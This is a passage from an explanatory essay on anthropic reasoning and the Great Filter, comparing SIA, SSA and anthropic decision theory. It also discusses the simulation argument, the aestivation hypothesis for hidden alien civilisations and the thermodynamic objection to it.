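and the coupon is worth buying at any price below £2/3. An average utilitarian cares about welfare per person, so the two gains count as one. The expected value is ½ − x, and the highest acceptable price is £1/2. The first bets like a follower of SIA and the second like a follower of SSA, though both believe that the coin has a probability of exactly 1/2.

Anthropic decision theory (ADT) extends this to people who are not identical. Under ADT, they look for a belief about how their choices are linked that will be true if they all accept it, then maximise expected utility using ordinary probabilities.

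Armstrong also found a counterpart to the reference class. If an average utilitarian also cares about a large number of bystanders, two gains in the tails world raise the average by almost twice as much as one gain would. The acceptable price therefore rises from £1/2 towards £2/3 as the number of bystanders grows, just as SSA approaches SIA when the reference class grows. But under ADT the price depends on whom you care about, and people can differ on that without any of them being wrong about the world.

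Anthropic decision theory also makes the Presumptuous Philosopher less strange. In Armstrong's version, there is one such philosopher in the small universe and a trillion trillion in the large one. A selfish philosopher bets at even odds because he doesn't value the others' winnings. A total utilitarian accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one because that many philosophers will win if the large universe is real. This is no stranger than betting on a small chance of a very large prize.

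ADT treats the fear of doom in the same way. Suppose an average utilitarian must choose between two coupons. One pays £1 if some event ensures humanity's survival, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated event of equal probability occurs. She will choose the second, because £1 adds less to the average in the larger population that survival would bring, while the second coupon might pay out in a small population. She acts as if survival were less likely, although she gives both events the same probability. Armstrong concluded that we have no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary probabilities warrant.

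Carlsmith finds anthropic decision theory (ADT) unsatisfying because it gives no guidance on what to believe. Someone who wonders whether most civilisations fail is asking what the world is like, and may want an answer before deciding what to do.

### Why a small q may leave the decision unchanged

To apply anthropic decision theory to Grace's worlds, suppose we offer everyone at the human stage a coupon that pays £1 if the filter is late. With three planets per world, a total utilitarian will pay up to 60p, which matches the SIA probability of 3/5. Someone who cares about the average welfare of the people at that stage will pay up to 33p. But a bet that pays out today is a poor model of a decision about existential risk, because most of what is at stake in that decision may be in the distant future.

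For those decisions, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives a total utilitarian a different formula, which weights each possible world by its prior probability times the number of copies of you in civilisations that go on to expand times the resources each of those civilisations will control. The number of copies in such civilisations is q times the number at the human stage. This product does not depend on q, because by Olson and Ord's P(q)/q rule a smaller q allows proportionally more human-stage civilisations.

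Suppose q, the chance that a civilisation in our position expands, is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.005, and that for every 100 such civilisations under the first hypothesis there are 10,000 under the second. Either way, 50 of them expand. Now suppose they all take a precaution that increases their chance of expanding by a tenth, from 0.5 to 0.55 or from 0.005 to 0.0055. Five more then expand under each hypothesis. The precaution is worth about the same under both, so a total utilitarian should weigh the hypotheses at their original even odds. Exactly one civilisation expands in each of Grace's three worlds, so the weights there are likewise 1:1:1.

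The result does not depend on ADT. Someone who accepts SIA and considers only the effects of their own civilisation's choice believes that q = 0.005 is a hundred times as likely as q = 0.5. But they also expect a hundredth as much future if q = 0.005, so they make the same decision.

The cancellation fails if the stakes do not shrink along with q. For someone who cares only about people alive now, saving lives in 10,000 civilisations is a hundred times as good as saving them in 100, so the small q gets a hundred times the weight. The small q also gets this extra weight if a precaution raises q by a fixed amount, such as one percentage point, instead of a fixed proportion. The cancellation also fails if most of the value lies in civilisations that survive for a very long time without leaving home. For an average utilitarian, extra copies do not multiply the value of a decision in the first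 place.

### SIA and SSA in a fuller model

The Center on Long-Term Risk compared the rules in a model that includes the number of hard steps, how long planets remain habitable, and the speed of expansion. It takes as evidence our date, the age of our planet and the absence of visible expanding civilisations. Without simulated observers, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe is as follows:

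| Rule | Prior with fewer hard steps | Balanced prior | Prior with more hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, only civilisations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

If we are alone, the early steps are enough to explain the empty sky, which therefore gives us little reason to expect failure. Under SIA we are almost certainly not alone, and the model reproduces Olson and Ord's shift towards a small q. However, the size of that shift is partly an artefact of the prior, which excludes any q below 0.01.

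For ADT with the balanced prior, the corresponding figures are 0.2 per cent for a total utilitarian and 89 per cent for an average utilitarian. These are weights for making decisions, and neither person need believe them as probabilities. The difference between belief and decision can be large. About 2.5 per cent of human-stage civilisations expand in the simulated world that best fits the evidence under SIA, compared with about 90 per cent in one that a total utilitarian would bet on when trying to influence the far future.

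The SSA results also depend on how long planets can stay habitable. Red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars, can shine for trillions of years, but nobody knows whether their planets can support advanced life. If habitable periods can be very long, we have arrived surprisingly early, and SSA then favours the hypothesis that expanding civilisations will soon leave no room for latecomers. With broad priors on every quantity, and the longest habitable period set to at least 30 billion years, the probability that we are alone falls to 59 per cent under SSA restricted to civilisations that have not expanded. It falls to 40 per cent if we assume only that no expanding civilisation has reached us, and allow that we may have failed to see one. Under SIA, we are almost certainly not alone, whether or not red dwarf planets can support advanced life.

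## Simulated observers and hidden civilisations

Someone can fully accept SIA and still reject Grace's conclusion. The three-worlds argument assumes that expanding civilisations do not create large numbers of people who wrongly believe they live at the human stage. If they do, those people also count under SIA, which may then favour worlds where expansion succeeds.

### Counting simulated people

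Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument describes how simulated observers might come to exist. A civilisation that had spread through space could have enough computing power to simulate its own past, including the minds of the people who lived then. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of those that gain the ability run many of them, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

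The argument leaves open which of the three possibilities is true, and the philosopher Teruji Thomas points out that, strictly speaking, it is not an argument for the third. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom gives the third a probability of only about 20 per cent. But a follower of SIA cannot assign it such a low probability, because it contains vastly more people in our position than the other two.

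Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, reached this conclusion while asking whether the evolution of human intelligence shows that artificial intelligence is feasible. They began with Grace's result, which they thought would hold even if explanations that make observers like us common had a prior of only 0.1 per cent. But this reasoning assumes that the old, empty galaxy we see is real. If computer simulations of brains can be conscious, SIA can make the simulation hypothesis nearly certain even when its prior is tiny.

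Nine years later, Xu (2021), in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, made this a direct objection to Grace and to Olson and Ord. Xu based the essay on interviews with Shulman. It compares two scenarios. In one, human-stage civilisations are common and nearly all of them fail to expand. In the other, some expand, and for each galaxy they simulate a trillion times as many people in our apparent position as the first scenario contains. If the two scenarios have equal prior probability, SIA favours the second by a trillion to one.

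Doubts about whether such simulations are possible, or conscious, make little difference. Even if these doubts reduced the prior odds of the second scenario to one in a million, SIA would still favour it by a million to one. This is the same reasoning as in the Presumptuous Philosopher, and Xu sees no consistent way to apply it to the filter but not to simulations.

Simulations are most numerous when expanding civilisations occupy nearly all the usable resources in the universe. Expansion is fast compared with the time a civilisation takes to evolve, so roughly one expanding civilisation per reachable region would be enough to do this. SIA gives little reason to favour one way of reaching that state over another. Human-stage civilisations could be rare and usually succeed, or be common and usually fail, as long as enough of them go on to expand. Xu concluded that, under SIA, we are probably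 in a simulation, but that SIA supports no strong view about late filters in unsimulated reality.

None of this is an endorsement of SIA. Xu prefers something close to anthropic decision theory, and Shulman and Bostrom remark that drawing such strong empirical conclusions from almost no observation may seem objectionable.

### What happens to the 1/q

The Center on Long-Term Risk added simulations to its model of expanding civilisations, and the simplest version shows exactly what they do to Olson and Ord's formula. Suppose there are n human-stage civilisations in our position and qn of them expand. Each of those then simulates K populations like ours. The total number of populations that could be us is

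n + Kqn = n(1 + Kq).

If K is large, the second term dominates, so the total is roughly proportional to qn. The result is the same whether each civilisation simulates its own history or a representative sample of all civilisations' histories.

With Olson and Ord's prior for how common civilisations are, n is on average proportional to 1/q. Their P(q)/q therefore becomes

P(q) × (1/q + K).

1/q comes from natural observers and K from simulated ones. When K is zero, the original shift towards a late filter remains, and when K is much larger than 1/q, the prior hardly changes. The table applies this to someone who starts with even odds between q = 0.5 and q = 0.005.

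| K | Probability that q = 0.005 | Probability that we are unsimulated | Probability that q = 0.005, if we are unsimulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| 100 | 75% | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.01% | 99% |

K could be far larger than a million. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites Bostrom's estimate that the resources of the Virgo Supercluster could simulate 10^29 human lives per second. About 10^11 people have lived so far, and the total is unlikely to pass 10^12 before expansion begins. One second of the supercluster's full capacity would therefore give a K of 10^17.

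Civilisations might instead run simulations in proportion to the territory they control. If they simulate their own past, SIA weights each world by the number of civilisations like ours that expand, multiplied by the resources each one gets. Anthropic decision theory gives a total utilitarian the same weights, so SIA again stops favouring a small q. But SIA still implies that we are probably not alone in the observable universe. In the Center's model, the probability that we are alone is at most 0.2 per cent under every assumption about simulations.

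Grace has questioned whether K would be large. The argument depends on how many simulated people are mistaken about where they are, and a civilisation with enormous computing power might have little use for such people. A reader discussing Grace's *Are we so good to simulate* imagined that each original civilisation simulates 100,000 others, of which 100 believe they are original. Most civilisations that believe they are original would then be wrong, even though most civilisations overall would be right about their position. Grace answered that this ratio of a hundred to one is what is in doubt, since a brain takes about as much computing whether or not it is in a simulation.

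That is a good reason to give simulations a low prior. Under SIA, though, the prior would have to be extraordinarily low to matter, because a one-in-a-billion chance of a K of 10^17 still adds 10^8 to the average. Followers of other rules can resist this conclusion more easily. *Why Doomsday Arguments Are Better than Simulation Arguments* argues that people sympathetic to doomsday reasoning should be especially reluctant to accept that they are simulated, partly by using a different reference class from Bostrom's. Under SIA, the choice of reference class makes no difference, because a broader class gains weight by having more observers and loses exactly as much because our own experiences become a smaller share of it.

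### Two kinds of bad news

The last column of the table contains the best reply to Xu. However many simulations there are, they have no bearing on the estimate of q for someone who is not in one. A commenter on the essay made this point by separating the question of whether we are simulated from three others:

- If we are simulated, does the unsimulated world have a large late filter? SIA gives no strong answer, as Xu said.
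- If we are unsimulated, does our world have a large late filter? Here SIA compares only the numbers of natural observers, so Grace's argument applies in full.
- If we are simulated, will our simulated civilisation spread to the simulated stars? Probably not, because a detailed simulation of an interstellar civilisation would cost vastly more than one of an early civilisation, so there should be many more of the cheap kind. Whoever runs ours will probably switch it off first.

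On this view, we should expect not to expand, whether or not we are simulated. The commenter was inclined to count the end of a simulation as a late filter too, and to treat the simulation hypothesis as one way Grace's prediction could come true. Another reader added that advanced civilisations would want to know how often others survive, so they would run many simulations of dangerous periods like ours. A large share of those would end in catastrophe.

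Preventing a nuclear war would not prevent a simulation shutdown, which could come at any time in a civilisation's history, for reasons unrelated to anything its members do. Calling both outcomes doom obscures this difference. Commenters on the Center on Long-Term Risk's report proposed distinguishing three outcomes: someone ends the simulation, an AI destroys humanity in the unsimulated world, or intelligence never leaves the unsimulated Earth. Only the last is a late filter in Grace's sense, since an AI that destroyed humanity would probably expand beyond Earth.

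The commenters on Xu's essay disagreed about which question should guide decisions. The commenter who distinguished the two questions thought that the first is almost never relevant, because it concerns a world other than our own, but that the second can be. Another commenter's first reaction was the opposite, though they had not thought it through. A third argument favours the second question. If you care mostly about the wider universe, and your choices affect far more of it if you are unsimulated, you should act as though you were more likely to be unsimulated than you believe. For example, if the probability of being unsimulated is one in ten thousand but a billion times as much is at stake in that case, that case should outweigh the other by about 100,000 to one.

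This argument is sound, but it supports a late filter less than it seems to. It relies on giving weight to the far future, which also cancels the 1/q in the decisions discussed earlier, where a precaution raises the chance of expansion by a fixed proportion. Someone who reasons this way should believe that q is probably small if we are unsimulated, but may still have no reason to choose differently.

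People who give most weight to those alive now have less reason to ignore the possibility that we are simulated. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2016, Tomasik argues that this possibility makes short-term help relatively more important. If our world is a short-lived simulation, it may have no distant future to protect, but we can still help the people in it today.

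### Aliens we cannot see

SIA favours worlds with many human-stage civilisations. An empty-looking sky is compatible with such worlds if advanced civilisations exist but are invisible, so even without simulations, SIA does not single out self-destruction. One participant in an online discussion of Grace's argument illustrated this with the following numbers.

| Hypothesis | Prior | After seeing an empty sky | After applying SIA |
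|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is common and visible | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Intelligence is common but invisible | 5% | 6.25% | 50% |
| Intelligence is common but destroys itself | 5% | 6.25% | 50% |
| Intelligence is rare | 70% | 87.5% | about 0% |

The final split is even only because the two surviving hypotheses began with equal priors. With priors of 9 per cent for invisibility and 1 per cent for self-destruction, it would be nine to one. SIA makes both far more probable but doesn't favour either over the other, so choosing between them requires ordinary evidence. The invisibility hypothesis also covers two very different situations. Advanced civilisations may have spread and enforce a rule against conspicuous activity, in which case the empty sky is no evidence that expansion usually fails. Or dust between the stars may destroy even slow spacecraft, so that expansion always fails but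 civilisations need not die out.

The most developed account of invisible aliens is the aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer counterpart of hibernation. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) bases it on the physics of computing and proposes that civilisations much older than ours spread quickly, secured their territory and then went dormant until the universe is colder.

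The reason to wait comes from Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can avoid most erasures by running reversibly, keeping enough information to retrace every step, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors and clear new memory. If T falls by a factor of ten, the same energy allows ten times as many erasures.

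The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin, and the expansion of the universe is cooling it. After roughly 1.4 trillion years it will settle near 10^−30 kelvin, so Sandberg and colleagues estimate that waiting could multiply the computation possible per unit of energy by 10^30. The mass-energy of the Earth could then power more computation than that of the whole observable universe could today. A civilisation might reasonably stop waiting much earlier, at about 10^−8 kelvin, below which further cooling no longer reduces the error rate. That would take some 270 billion years and still multiply its computing by hundreds of millions.

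For this to explain the empty sky, the sleepers must be able to coordinate among themselves, defend their territory and leave few traces. The last condition can be tested. Matter that escapes from galaxies during the wait is lost for good, so a careful civilisation might interfere with star formation or steer galaxies away from collisions. Sandberg and colleagues argued that moving galaxies would be highly visible, and that the lack of any sign of it already counts against sleepers who want to save as much mass-energy as possible. One of the three repeated the worry in a post, *Hidden universal expansion*. Even if everyone were asleep, automated systems should be gathering gas and keeping stars from drifting away, and it is hard to see why a civilisation would permanently conceal this work.

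### The objection from thermodynamics

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argued that civilisations would gain nothing by waiting for the universe to cool before computing. They objected that the calculation behind the hypothesis assumes a computer can get rid of its disorder only by releasing heat into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of matter that could absorb the disorder instead.

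When two bodies are at different temperatures, an engine that runs on the heat flowing from the hot one to the cold one can power a machine that erases bits, and the cold body can absorb the resulting entropy. This continues until their temperatures are equal. The number of bits erased depends on how far the bodies were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of deep space. A civilisation that does this work now therefore does not reduce how much it can do later.

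Waiting helps a civilisation only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has brought all of it to one temperature. Bennett and colleagues confirmed that, in a simple model of this case, the number of possible erasures grows as 1/T. But such a universe would look nothing like ours, which has hot stars and cold planets. They concluded that a cooling background gives a civilisation an extra incentive to seize as much of the universe as possible, including matter that is already inert.

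If they are right, civilisations lose their main reason to lie dormant, and the empty sky again needs another explanation. They did mention, with some humour, a different way to hide. Dark matter might be ordinary mass that a powerful civilisation has stored in a form that barely interacts with anything and so wastes little of its potential.

### From SIA to sleeping aliens

Of these writers, only Sandberg and colleagues connect SIA with aestivation. They argue that SIA favours the aestivation hypothesis because a universe where civilisations save their resources may eventually contain far more observers than one where they use them early.

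That step needs care, because we know that we appear to live early. As in Grace's three worlds, we do not count observers who know they live at a later stage. Trillions of people who wake in a cold universe therefore do not raise the probability that we live among sleepers, unless they have experiences like ours. Sandberg and colleagues come close to this point when they say that both SIA and SSA may support the view that we are in a historical simulation run after the sleepers wake.

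Another possible route from SIA to aestivation has to be inferred by combining Sandberg and colleagues' paper with Grace's argument. If sleepers let young civilisations arise, the universe could contain as many human-stage civilisations as it would if all such civilisations destroyed themselves, and SIA would favour both hypotheses equally. This argument depends on the sleepers tolerating newcomers. Sandberg and colleagues note that the simplest way to stop newcomers from causing trouble is to prevent them from evolving, which our existence rules out here.

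### Would hidden neighbours be good news?

A dormant civilisation would probably tolerate young civilisations only within limits. It would want to protect its resources, so Sandberg and colleagues expect it to leave machines on guard to stop young civilisations from wasting them, for example by banning the launch of self-replicating probes for large-scale space colonisation. Eventually the dormant civilisation would have to cap the young civilisations' technology or admit them to its own society.

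A ban would be much better than extinction for anyone who mainly wants humanity to survive, but it could be almost as bad for anyone who hopes that our descendants will settle other galaxies. The value of q is equally small in both cases. Admission would be better for both groups, though it would leave us with little say over how anyone uses the resources around us.

A civilisation that hides only temporarily is more alarming. *Hidden universal expansion* suggests that an expanding civilisation might postpone conspicuous engineering until it has surrounded its neighbours. If we saw it coming a century in advance, we might launch ships fast enough that it could never catch them, and our descendants could develop ways to fight back during the long flight. In this scenario, we see nothing because the civilisation is hiding to leave us no time to escape.

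It is also a weak explanation for the empty sky. The post's author accepted that it works only if we live between the arrival of a civilisation's light and the arrival of its ships. If the ships travel at 0.9 of the speed of light, roughly 27 per cent of the expanding civilisations whose light has had time to reach us would still have ships on the way. At 0.99, only 3 per cent would.
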